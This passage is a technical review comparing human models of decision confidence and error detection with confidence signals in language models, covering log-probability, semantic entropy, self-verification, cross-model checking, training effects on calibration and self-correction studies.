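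The analysis covered 86 people. Each step up the confidence scale multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.9 among those who answered first, and by about 1.5 among those who saw the word but rated their confidence before answering. The difference is in the predicted direction but only just reaches significance (p = 0.046 on a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.09). Average confidence was slightly lower after answering (2.83 compared with 2.93), but not significantly.

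Even a firmer result would not support only the second-order model. People who rate after answering also have more time to process what they saw, and the post-decisional model predicts that more evidence will improve their ratings. Siedlecka and colleagues think their results fit best with evidence accumulating in two stages. They also suspect that people chose silently as soon as they saw the word. In that case, the second group could already have used their choice when they rated their confidence, and the experiment would have compared ratings made before and after a key press.

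An experiment by Kvam and colleagues (2015) controlled better for time. People watched moving dots, then either chose a direction or made an arbitrary mouse click before rating their confidence. Their ratings were more accurate and less extreme when they had chosen a direction. This matches both predictions, but Kvam and colleagues explained it differently. They proposed that choosing interferes with how people take in later evidence, which was available because the dots stayed visible after the choice.

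Fleming and others intervened in the action more directly, using a magnetic pulse to stimulate the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. Fleming and Daw report that stimulation lowered confidence on correct trials when it conflicted with the person's response and raised confidence when it matched, without changing accuracy. So signals from the action do affect confidence. The second-order model also implies that these signals should be informative about whether the answer is right, but the evidence for this is less favourable. Filevich, Koß and Faivre (2020), in *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance*, report higher confidence without better discrimination between correct and incorrect answers. *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions* similarly reports that people became more confident, but no more accurate,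 when a response took more physical effort. They may treat effort as a sign of certainty without inferring anything about the evidence behind their choice.

### Error signals in the brain

When people make a mistake in a fast task, the voltage over the front of the scalp dips around the time they respond. Researchers call this dip the error-related negativity (ERN) and trace it to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Its timing suggests that the brain has begun to register the error by the time the hand moves. Fleming and Daw note that accumulating evidence in successive stages may be too slow to explain such rapid detection, which would favour a signal that runs in parallel with the decision.

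The ERN has other explanations, however. In one influential account, it reflects conflict between two responses that are active at once. In another, it signals that an action has turned out worse than the brain had learned to expect in that situation. The second-order model also relies on a disagreement between signals, but it uses the disagreement to calculate the probability of an error. An ERN doesn't show that the brain calculates this probability.

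In *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015) followed the signal from the choice to the moment when people reported an error. They recorded electrical brain activity (EEG) from 28 people who saw a stream of colour words. Participants had to press a button when the word and its ink colour differed, and hold back when they matched or when the word repeated the previous one. If they pressed by mistake, they had to press a second button as soon as they noticed. They failed to hold back on about 43% of the trials where they should have, and reported 68% of these errors.

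The researchers focused on the centro-parietal positivity, a signal recorded over the middle and back of the head. In earlier experiments, it had risen as people gathered evidence for a choice and reached a fixed level when they responded. After errors that people later reported, it kept rising. The faster it rose, the sooner they pressed the second button, and it reached about the same level just before each of these presses. After unnoticed errors and correct presses, it faded. The median report came 560 milliseconds after the word had left the screen, so the later evidence could not have come from continuing to look at the word.

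This is strong evidence that processing after the choice contributes to error detection. By then, the brain seems to be collecting evidence on a different question from the one behind the original choice. Before the choice, the centro-parietal signal rose whether the evidence favoured pressing or holding back. Afterwards, it rose only when people were about to report an error. Slow rhythmic activity over the front of the head, which Murphy and colleagues attribute to the medial frontal cortex, also predicted how quickly people would report an error, and did so about 350 milliseconds before the centro-parietal signal did. A statistical analysis suggested that this frontal activity affected the timing of reports partly by speeding up the later accumulation of evidence.

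The frontal activity could be a separate source of evidence about errors, as the second-order model allows. It could also make the brain re-examine its memory of the word, which would be closer to the post-decisional model. Murphy and colleagues consider both possibilities but can't decide between them, because they did not manipulate the frontal activity. They also did not model how the evidence for the choice relates to the evidence for the error, which is the relation that distinguishes the two models. The ERN did not differ between the errors that people reported and those they missed.

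The task may also favour late detection. The errors people noticed were faster than their correct presses (a median of 457 milliseconds compared with 511), while the errors they missed were slower (543). Many of the noticed errors may have been premature presses, made before the person had finished reading the word. Someone who misread the word would have had less chance of noticing the error.

*Metacognitive evaluation of postdecisional perceptual representations* (Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian, 2024) found that events long after a perceptual decision affect confidence in it. When people judged simple visual features, their confidence became less accurate as the delay before the cue to respond grew, especially if another image followed and disrupted processing of the first. When they made higher-level judgements about the same images, extra time helped. These results also suggest that the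 evidence behind confidence can change after the decision, for better or worse.

Much of the research on error signals uses speeded responses, whereas research on confidence mostly uses images that are hard to see. Boldt and Yeung (2015) linked the two lines of research by recording EEG during a visual discrimination task. According to Fleming and Daw, the patterns of brain activity that marked detected errors also predicted how confident people were in their correct choices. This supports the idea of a single scale from certainty of being wrong to certainty of being right. Both the post-decisional and the second-order models have such a scale, so the finding does not favour either.

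### Losing confidence without losing accuracy

Studies of brain damage and inactivation show that confidence can change while choices remain just as accurate. Fleming and Daw describe an experiment by Komura and colleagues in which monkeys judged motion and could opt out of difficult trials. When the researchers inactivated neurons in the pulvinar, a region deep in the brain, the monkeys opted out more often but judged the motion as well as before. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex in rodents had a similar effect. People with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex performed a visual task with normal accuracy, but their confidence followed their accuracy less closely than normal.

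These dissociations count against a strict first-order model, but they don't show that confidence relies on separate evidence. Even if the brain derived confidence only from the decision signal, damage to the pathway that does this would impair confidence without affecting the choice.

Recordings from the frontal pole, the foremost part of the brain, come closer to showing an evaluation of the answer. Tsujimoto and colleagues found neurons there in monkeys that encoded the chosen response around the time of feedback. The encoding differed between right and wrong choices before the monkey received the feedback. The same region therefore had information about both the choice and its correctness, which second-order inference would need. Fleming and Daw regard this only as potentially consistent with their model, since the recordings don't show how the information about correctness arose.

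### Which models fit human confidence best?

*How Do Humans Give Confidence?* (Shekhar and Rahnev, 2023) was apparently the first paper to fit the second-order model to people's choices and confidence ratings, as part of a comparison of 14 models. It used three large data sets from simple visual tasks, with 59, 20 and 45 people who each completed between 1,600 and 3,500 trials.

The second-order model was not the best fit in any of the three data sets. In the first two, the best fit came from a model in which confidence uses the decision signal with extra noise that grows as the evidence becomes stronger. In the third, it came from a model in which people consider only the evidence for the option they chose. Shekhar and Rahnev then combined the extra noise with the assumption that people also take into account how visible the stimulus was. This hybrid outperformed both of the earlier best-fitting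 models in all three data sets.

All of these models start from a single stream of evidence. The results therefore count against the view that ordinary confidence ratings depend on a parallel signal and Bayesian inference about one's own choice. They count less against the broader idea that the decision signal and the evaluative signal differ, since added noise is enough to make them differ. The comparison used choices and ratings but not response times. It also could not reliably identify the SDRM even in simulated data, so it is not a clean test of that model against the others.

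Which model fits best also depends on the task. In Rausch's comparison of 11 models, two that add stimulus visibility to the decision evidence fitted best when people judged masked orientations, faint patterns or moving dots. When people compared the lengths of lines, the best model based confidence on evidence gathered in parallel with the decision, and when they compared numbers of dots, the decision signal alone was enough. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* reports that a model that adds visibility to the decision evidence also fitted ratings of how clearly people saw a stimulus better than a post-decisional model or one with two separate channels.

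The models that performed best most often do not readily explain error detection. Extra noise can only degrade the evidence behind the choice, and visibility, like difficulty in general, does not indicate which answer is correct. These models may describe how people rate their confidence in judgments about a faint pattern, but they do not explain how Murphy and colleagues' participants noticed two thirds of their errors without feedback.

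## Which signals in a language model could play the two roles?

Researchers can compute several candidates for the decision signal and the evaluative signal directly in a language model, whereas in people they have to infer both signals from behaviour and brain recordings. The candidates differ in how much they share with the process that produced the answer.

### Log-probability and repeated sampling

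The token log-probability comes from the same logits that select each token, so it is the natural decision signal. It is available as soon as the answer is complete.

Agreement, also called self-consistency, takes more computation. Researchers sample answers to the same question many times and use the share that match a given answer as the model's confidence in it. Unlike P(IK), this doesn't require knowing the right answer. But it adds little new evidence. For a one-token answer sampled at a temperature of 1, the share of matching samples only estimates the probability the model assigned to that token, which can be computed exactly from the logits.

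Sampling can add something when the same answer has several wordings. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and others introduced in 2023, groups samples that have the same meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

where p(g) is the share of samples in group g. Suppose that ten samples for the hare's nest question give "burrow" four times, "form" three times, "a form" twice and "warren" once. The groups have shares of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.94. If all ten samples say "burrow", it is zero. In the first case, the grouping also puts "form" ahead of "burrow" without any new information.

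### Errors that every sample repeats

Sampling detects errors well when a model's guesses vary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn. The disagreement alone shows that at least two of the dates are wrong.

Suppose that a model has learned a firm but false association between hares and burrows, and gives "burrow" a probability of 0.97. If we sample fifteen answers, there is a 63% chance that all of them will be "burrow", in which case the semantic entropy will be zero. The same would be true of a correct answer with a probability of 0.97. More samples can't distinguish the two cases, because they only provide information about the model's distribution over answers, which is equally concentrated in both.

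Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They count a wrong greedy answer as one if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all match its meaning. A model can make such an error without being nearly certain, because a low temperature makes its most likely answer come up more often. An answer with a probability of 0.8, against a single alternative at 0.2, would come up in 94% of these samples, and all 15 would match it about 40% of the time.

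Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Tan and colleagues then tested how well several measures separate right answers from each kind of error. The AUROCs below are for trivia questions answered by Qwen 2.5 7B, which Kumaran and colleagues also used to replicate their error-detection results.

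| Measure | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy almost inevitably does badly here, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed, and right answers can hardly have lower entropy. Comparing token probability with the probability of "True" is more informative. On self-consistent trivia errors, the probability of "True" did better in all four models tested, by 0.06 to 0.21. This suggests that a model judging a finished answer can use information that its original preference lacks. On science questions, though, the probability of "True" did better in only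 two of the four models.

Agreement can mislead in more capable models too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 samples that 53 people collected for a graduate computing course. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the entries for a set of difficult science questions, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Part of this agreement reflected a tendency to choose options by their position in the multiple-choice list.

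### Asking the model about its finished answer

The other candidate signals within a single model require the model to process its answer as part of a new input. Kadavath and others at Anthropic did this in 2022 by asking a model whether its answer was true and using the probability of the token "True" as confidence. Calibration improved when they included more worked examples in the prompt.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ask for "Yes" or "No" without examples and divide by the total probability of the two words:

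confidence = p(Yes) / [p(Yes) + p(No)]

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.45, "No" has 0.15 and other tokens share the rest, confidence is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. Using 0.45 itself would mix the model's judgement with its tendency to reply in the requested format. This division raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.78 for Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions, but it made almost no difference for the larger Gemma 3 12B. The Y or N verdict in verification is a coarser version of the same measure, since the model outputs whichever letter is more probable.

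Verbal confidence also comes from logits that the model computes after its answer, but those logits select a phrase or number. The model may have learned to use some phrases more often than others, regardless of the answer. Both measures can therefore have their own biases, as Gemma's lean towards Y shows. They could also contain evidence that the log-probability lacks, though computing them after the answer doesn't guarantee this. On 50 science questions, Ding found that agreement correlated with correctness at 0.31, verbal confidence at 0.21 and the probability of "True" at 0.19. These estimates were too uncertain to rank the three measures.

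### How one network could produce two signals

A model uses the same weights to answer and to judge, but its input changes. When it answers, the input contains only the question, and the model computes p(burrow | question) as part of a distribution over its whole vocabulary. When it judges, the input also contains "burrow", and the model computes p(Y | question, burrow) to choose between Y and N. The architecture doesn't require these two probabilities to rise and fall together. For example, the word "burrow" might activate an association with rabbits and digging that the question alone did not, and this could conflict with what the model has learned about hares.

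The two signals would still be correlated because both depend on the same stored associations, so one false association can distort both. The network may also recover part of its original preference when it processes the question and answer again. It predicts each answer token from the text before it, and later positions can attend to some of the activations behind those predictions. If the judgement used only this recovered preference, it would be a noisy copy of the decision signal and could not show that another answer was better.

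Kumaran and colleagues compare the two processes to recall and recognition in human memory. In recall, a person reconstructs something from a cue, while in recognition they judge an item that is already present. Someone asked to name a hare's nest might fail to recall "form" but still recognise that "burrow" is wrong.

For the recall side, Kumaran and colleagues rely on Meng and others (2022), who found that factual associations are stored in the weights of particular layers. In this account, the subject of a question activates a stored association, which produces the answer. The log-probability measures how strongly that association was activated, so a false association can score high. For the recognition side, Kumaran and colleagues propose that activations at the PANL measure how well the question and the completed answer fit together. This measure would not depend on whether retrieval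 had succeeded.

The analogy explains why the signals might differ, but it is weaker evidence that they do. In people, recall and recognition depend on partly different brain systems, whereas in a language model the same layers process both inputs. The tasks also differ. People can recognise something by its familiarity, but judging whether an answer is true requires comparing its content with the question. Familiarity is a poor guide to truth because widespread misconceptions are familiar too. Experiments are needed to establish whether a model makes this comparison or mostly reuses its original preference.

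### Is judging easier than answering?

Kalai and colleagues derive a mathematical relation between generating valid outputs and judging whether an output is valid. They divide all plausible outputs into valid outputs, V, and errors, E. A model's generative error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to errors. To use the same model as a judge, they accept an output only if its probability under the model is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

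They then consider a test in which half the items are valid outputs from the training distribution and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. If the judge misclassifies a share err_iiv of these items (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to accepted outputs and the total probability the training distribution gives them. It measures miscalibration at one threshold, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining normally keeps it small. They also assume that the training data contain no errors. The errors in real data would tend to raise the generative error rate further.

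A version of the result covers questions. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the judge misclassifies 20% of items and δ is zero, the model must err at least 39% of the time. Generating is harder in this sense because the model has to avoid putting probability on any of the wrong dates, while the judge considers one candidate at a time.

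This does not show that a model has a second signal. The judge in the theorem uses the decision signal, which is the probability the model gave to the output. It accepts any birthday with a probability above 1/364, or about 0.3%. The model's most probable response almost always exceeds that, so the judge would accept nearly all of its greedy answers, including the wrong ones. The judge can still do well on the test because half the items are random errors, many of which the model would rarely produce. The model's own errors are harder to reject because they are the wrong answers to which it gave the highest probability.

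Gemma's results are consistent with this difference. Kumaran and colleagues used another model to write wrong answers to 1,929 trivia questions and asked Gemma to verify them, presented as "the candidate's answer". Its d′ was 2.57 for plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for unrelated ones, compared with 1.67 for its own answers in the main experiment. However, these figures aren't directly comparable, because some of the supplied errors were on questions that Gemma could answer, whereas its own errors were only on questions that it got wrong. Gemma could also have rejected many of the supplied answers because their log-probabilities were low, so its success with them doesn't require a separate evaluative signal.

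### A second model as the checker

Using another model to check the answer changes both the weights and the input. As with the second person who watches the same dots, the benefit depends on how noisy the checker's evidence is and how much of that noise it shares with the model that answered.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. They then used probes on a second model's activations to check answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. On self-consistent errors in science, a probe on Qwen's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.813, but combining the two gave 0.845, so the smaller model added some independent evidence. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the checker, the combined score rose to 0.869, and the best combination gave no weight to the probe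 on the original model. The 72B checker may therefore have helped mainly because it contained more knowledge.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found much more overlap between models. It compared 71 models' answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. This is compatible with the 9.6% figure, because that figure includes questions the second model answered correctly and counts only errors it repeated in every sample.

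From the 60% figure, we can estimate how many errors a checker would miss. Suppose the checker approves an answer whenever it would have given the same one, and that it also answers wrongly on half of the questions the first model gets wrong. It would then approve 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the first model's errors, compared with about 17% if the models chose wrong options independently. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges gave less accurate models too much credit because the judges marked shared mistakes as correct.

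Adding more checkers doesn't remove this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges and estimated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges gives the same result:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

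If the correlation stayed at 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

A second model can still be useful where sampling fails. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) found that when one model's samples agreed, different models disagreed with each other more if the answer was wrong. But a second model's success in catching an error doesn't show whether the first model could have detected it.

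### How training changes the signals

How these signals relate to accuracy also depends on training. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example responses, favour probabilities that match the frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning instead increases the probability of outputs that earn a reward, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) increases the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning and DPO push probabilities towards 0 or 1, even when an answer has only a slight advantage.

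To test this, they trained Qwen3 4B further on the same data with SFT, DPO and GRPO (a common form of reinforcement learning). Their evaluation combines two kinds of signal. In four classification tasks, confidence is the probability of the chosen label, which is a decision signal. In three mathematics and trivia tasks, it is the model's Yes-or-No judgement of its own answer. The averages from their results are as follows.

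| Training | Label probability: AUROC | Label probability: ECE | Self-judgement: AUROC | Self-judgement: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| SFT | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| GRPO | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| DPO | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

SFT clearly improved both signals. The paper's summary says that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but these figures only partly support this. Both methods slightly improved calibration. GRPO also improved the discrimination of the self-judgements, while DPO reduced it, mainly because of a large fall on the mathematics problems. Qwen3 4B had already undergone reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the results show that SFT can repair its confidence but don't measure how much the earlier reinforcement learning damaged it. The training data also included questions from the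 same seven tasks about whether the model's answers were correct, so the gain in self-judgement may not extend to other tasks.

The repair also made confidence more graded. Xie and colleagues had the model look up information whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. For the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions it looked up from 25% to 31%, because most confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change in threshold increased the share from 2% to 84%.

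Ordinary fine-tuning can instead make confident errors more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained models with their released instruction-following versions on 22,267 factual questions. The pretrained models each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with a typical token probability of at least 0.95, while the instruction-following versions each gave between 560 and 2,061. The instruction-following versions were also confident more often when they were right, so the increase in confident errors partly reflects higher confidence overall. But the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong also rose, from 3–4% to 11–26%. Some of the change came from the chat format, though most of the instruction-following versions still made several times as many confident errors as their pretrained counterparts when both received the same plain prompt.

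Huang and colleagues followed one model family through successive stages of training and found that SFT concentrated its probabilities on fewer answers. DPO then widened the lead of the chosen answer, even when it was wrong. The SFT result conflicts with any general claim that SFT preserves calibration. The difference may come from the training data. Xie and colleagues trained their model on the tasks they tested and included the model's own correct solutions, whereas ordinary instruction tuning covers a much broader range of requests.

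Training also made sampling less useful. In the instruction-following models, 68% of the confident errors recurred in repeated samples, and the AUROC of semantic entropy fell to 0.51, from 0.78 in the pretrained models. Huang and colleagues also tried five remedies that require no further training, including one that asked the model to reconsider its answer. When they required each remedy to keep at least 97% of the right answers, none removed more than about 8% of the confident errors. An evaluative signal would be most valuable for these errors, but simply prompting these 7- to 14-billion-parameter models to reconsider their answers revealed few of them.

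## Do language models behave as if they had a second signal?

If Gemma's Y and N verdicts reflected only the strength of its original preference, ranking its answers by log-probability would reproduce them. Kumaran and colleagues could test this because they collected an answer, a confidence rating, a verdict and a second answer for each of 7,227 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia dataset.

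### The verify-then-correct experiment

For each question, Gemma 3 27B first gave a short answer and chose one of the ten confidence phrases. The prompt included an instruction not to reason or explain, and decoding was greedy.

A new prompt then contained the same question, the answer after the words "Your answer", and an instruction to reply with only Y or N. The prompt did not include the confidence rating, so Gemma could not have copied its verdict from the rating.

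The last prompt contained the question, the answer and the verdict, and asked what Gemma believed the correct answer to be. This prompt did not forbid reasoning, and many replies were long and hedged. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marked both sets of answers. Its marks agreed with exact text matching on 93.2% of first answers and 83.8% of second answers.

Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, which gives the d′ of 1.67 and criterion of −1.34 worked out earlier. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt, a net gain of about 267 questions. The significance test that Kumaran and colleagues report also lets us estimate the changes in each direction, since its statistic is

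(gains − losses)² / (gains + losses) = 202.3

With a difference of 267, this implies that about 310 answers went from wrong to right and about 40 from right to wrong.

A first-order system with accurate probabilities would lose accuracy by switching to its second choice, so the gain needs another explanation. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the gain requires a separate evaluation of the answer, because greedy decoding rules out a lucky second sample. But the last prompt also allowed reasoning, which the first prompt had forbidden. Gemma might have done equally well by answering the question again with permission to reason. The experiment has no condition that tests this. The verdicts are better evidence of a separate evaluation, because Gemma gave each one as a single letter, without written reasoning.

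### What predicts the verdict?

The log-probability of Gemma's answers separated its two verdicts with an AUROC of 0.668. The AUROC would have been 1 if Gemma had output N whenever the log-probability fell below some cut-off. Adding stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.832, and stated confidence had about five times the weight of log-probability in the combined model.

Some of the 0.668 arises because right answers tend to have both higher log-probabilities and Y verdicts. Looking only at wrong answers removes this effect. Log-probability then predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.481, no better than guessing, while stated confidence reached 0.737. Gemma had initially assigned about the same probability to the wrong answers it later rejected as to those it later endorsed.

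The paper's appendix gives different values for wrong answers, 0.530 for log-probability and 0.703 for confidence, and does not explain the difference. The appendix covers 30 more trials than the main behavioural results (7,223 compared with 7,193), but those trials would have to be very unusual to change both values this much. A different regression method is also unlikely to be the cause, because the AUROC of a single measure depends only on how it ranks the answers. Cross-validation can lower the AUROC of an uninformative measure to slightly below 0.5, but that would not explain the gap for confidence.

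In the main text, log-probability and the correctness of the answer together predict the verdict with an AUROC of 0.766. The appendix gives 0.843 for correctness alone, which matches the counts of verdicts. Adding log-probability should not make the prediction so much worse, so the two analyses may have used different data or different marking. In both, though, confidence predicts the verdict on wrong answers much better than chance, while log-probability is close to chance.

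These results rule out a simple cut-off on log-probability. They also count against a noisy cut-off, which would weaken the relation among wrong answers but not remove it. They do not rule out every first-order account, because the model's output probabilities contain more information than the mean log-probability of one answer. For example, Gemma might reject "burrow" because "form" had a similar probability, and the comparison does not include the gap between an answer's probability and the runner-up's. Stated confidence could also predict the verdict without tracking whether the answer is right.

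### A smaller model and a different task

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,500 trivia questions. Its accuracy was lower but rose by a similar amount, from 58.5% to 63.2%. It was about as sensitive to its errors as Gemma (d′ = 1.63) but was less biased towards Y (c = −0.83). As a result, it rejected 5% of its right answers and about half of its wrong ones, compared with 31% of wrong answers for Gemma.

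Across all of Qwen's answers, log-probability predicted the verdict better than stated confidence did (0.750 compared with 0.703). Among wrong answers, stated confidence was the better predictor (0.655 compared with 0.534). So log-probability again had little to do with which errors the model rejected, although stated confidence predicted those rejections less well than it did in Gemma.

Detection was much weaker on the MNLI labelling task, with a d′ of 0.70 over 9,888 items. Gemma almost never changed its answer on entailment or contradiction items, so Kumaran and colleagues concentrated on 3,395 neutral items, where d′ was 0.53. Gemma endorsed 55% of its right answers there and 34% of its wrong ones. Because it had more right answers than wrong ones, it rejected about 910 of each, so an N verdict was correct only about half the time.

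Accuracy on these items nevertheless rose from 59.4% to 66.1%. Gemma changed 73% of the wrong answers it had rejected but only 40% of the right ones. About 590 answers went from wrong to right and about 370 from right to wrong. The last prompt in this task asked for only a label, so written reasoning can't explain the gain. Some information that favoured right answers must have affected the second answer without showing up in the verdict. That information could still be first-order if, for example, the first prompt's wording biased Gemma towards one label and the last prompt's wording did not.

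Stated confidence was also less useful on MNLI. Among wrong answers, it predicted the verdict with an AUROC of only 0.567. Among the answers Gemma endorsed, its average confidence was slightly higher for the wrong ones (0.61) than for the right ones (0.57).

### Wrong answers from another model

Gemma's lean towards Y on trivia questions could mean that it favours its own answers. The experiment with supplied wrong answers, mentioned earlier, helps test this. Gemma checked its own answer to each question and three wrong ones written by GPT-4o: one plausible, one related to the topic but clearly wrong, and one unrelated.

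| Wrong answer shown | d′ | Criterion | Share endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 1.78 | −1.14 | 59% |
| Plausible | 2.57 | −0.78 | 31% |
| Related but clearly wrong | 3.07 | −0.33 | 11% |
| Unrelated | 5.08 | −0.14 | 2% |

The criterion moves towards zero as the answers become less plausible. In a figure caption, Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as showing that the lean towards Y is specific to answers Gemma generated itself, while in the accompanying text they attribute the lean to the difficulty of the judgement.

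On the second interpretation, Gemma says Y to any answer that seems good enough, and its threshold never moves. Less plausible answers fall further below the threshold, so fewer of them get a Y. The criterion c still moves towards zero, because in signal detection theory it is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the average right and wrong answers, and less plausible wrong answers lower that midpoint. We can check this interpretation by measuring the threshold from the average right answer instead, which gives d′/2 − c. The result is nearly constant, at 2.03 for Gemma's own answers, 2.07 for plausible ones and 1.87 for clearly wrong ones. It is 2.68 for unrelated answers, but that estimate is unreliable because Gemma endorsed almost every right answer there.

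The experiment can't separate the effect of authorship from that of plausibility, because Gemma's own errors are also the wrong answers to which it assigned the highest probability. A fair test would attribute the same wrong answer to Gemma in one condition and to someone else in another.

### The same error under a different name

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted an error into either the model's own turn or the user's message and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the proportional drop in this rate when the error is in the model's turn instead of the user's. If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering.

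The inserted errors include ones like 1 + 1 = 3, which these models would rarely make themselves. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. So attributing an error to someone else helps a great deal when the error is one the model would rarely make, but it helps little with the errors that models make naturally. This suggests that Gemma has difficulty with its own errors mostly because they are plausible, rather than because it wrote them, although Tsui tested different models on different tasks.

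Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In most of the data sets he examined for training ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models must have been able to correct many errors they normally leave uncorrected.

A model can also work around an error without mentioning it. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, inserted a wrong intermediate claim into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the same claim under another label, such as a user message or a stored memory. Qwen 2.5 72B explicitly rejected the claim in 17% of arithmetic problems when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 70% when it also appeared as a stored memory. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning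 raised the rate by only 7 percentage points, so most of the increase did not come from drawing attention to the claim.

Relabelling significantly increased explicit rejection in 10 of 12 model-task combinations, though with only 30 problems in each. It made little difference to final-answer accuracy, because the models often recalculated the correct result without commenting on the mistake. Counting explicit rejections would therefore underestimate how often a model had the information to reject the claim.

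Labels affect recent models too. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored texts higher when a label attributed the text to them than when it named another author. Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own work after the analysis excluded two that barely distinguished good texts from bad. The models were rating quality rather than checking facts, but the results show that a label can shift a judgement even when the text stays the same. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model in a medical evaluation ranked its own answer higher than the other judges ranked it. That could happen even if authorship had no effect, because a model relies on the same beliefs when it writes an answer and when it judges it.

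### Do models improve their answers unaided?

Early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review their answer and then answer again. After one round, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. GPT-3.5's accuracy barely changed on the same problems but fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice common-sense questions, apparently because the review pushed it towards other options that looked relevant.

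When the researchers used the answer key to stop the models from changing right answers, accuracy rose instead. The main problem was therefore deciding which answers to change. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reached a similar conclusion about mistakes within a chain of reasoning.

These declines don't show that the models had no information about their errors. When most answers are already right, a model can gain only if it rarely rejects right answers. GPT-4 got only 4.5 of every 100 mathematics problems wrong. Fixing a third of those errors would have gained it 1.5 points, but changing 1.6% of its right answers to wrong ones would have cancelled that gain. Gemma's lean towards Y makes it miss many errors, but it also protects its right answers.

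Huang, Chen and colleagues also found that some reported gains came from a poor first prompt. In one task, models had to write text that included a list of given concepts. With the prompts from an earlier study, self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. With a clearer first prompt, models scored 81.8 without correction, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. Gemma's gain on trivia questions may also have come from a poor first prompt.

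More recent models do better, especially when they can check an answer against explicit rules. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. One task was Boolean satisfiability, in which the model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved from 97% to 100%. The check provides evidence that did not exist until the answer was complete, much like the later impression in the post-decisional model.

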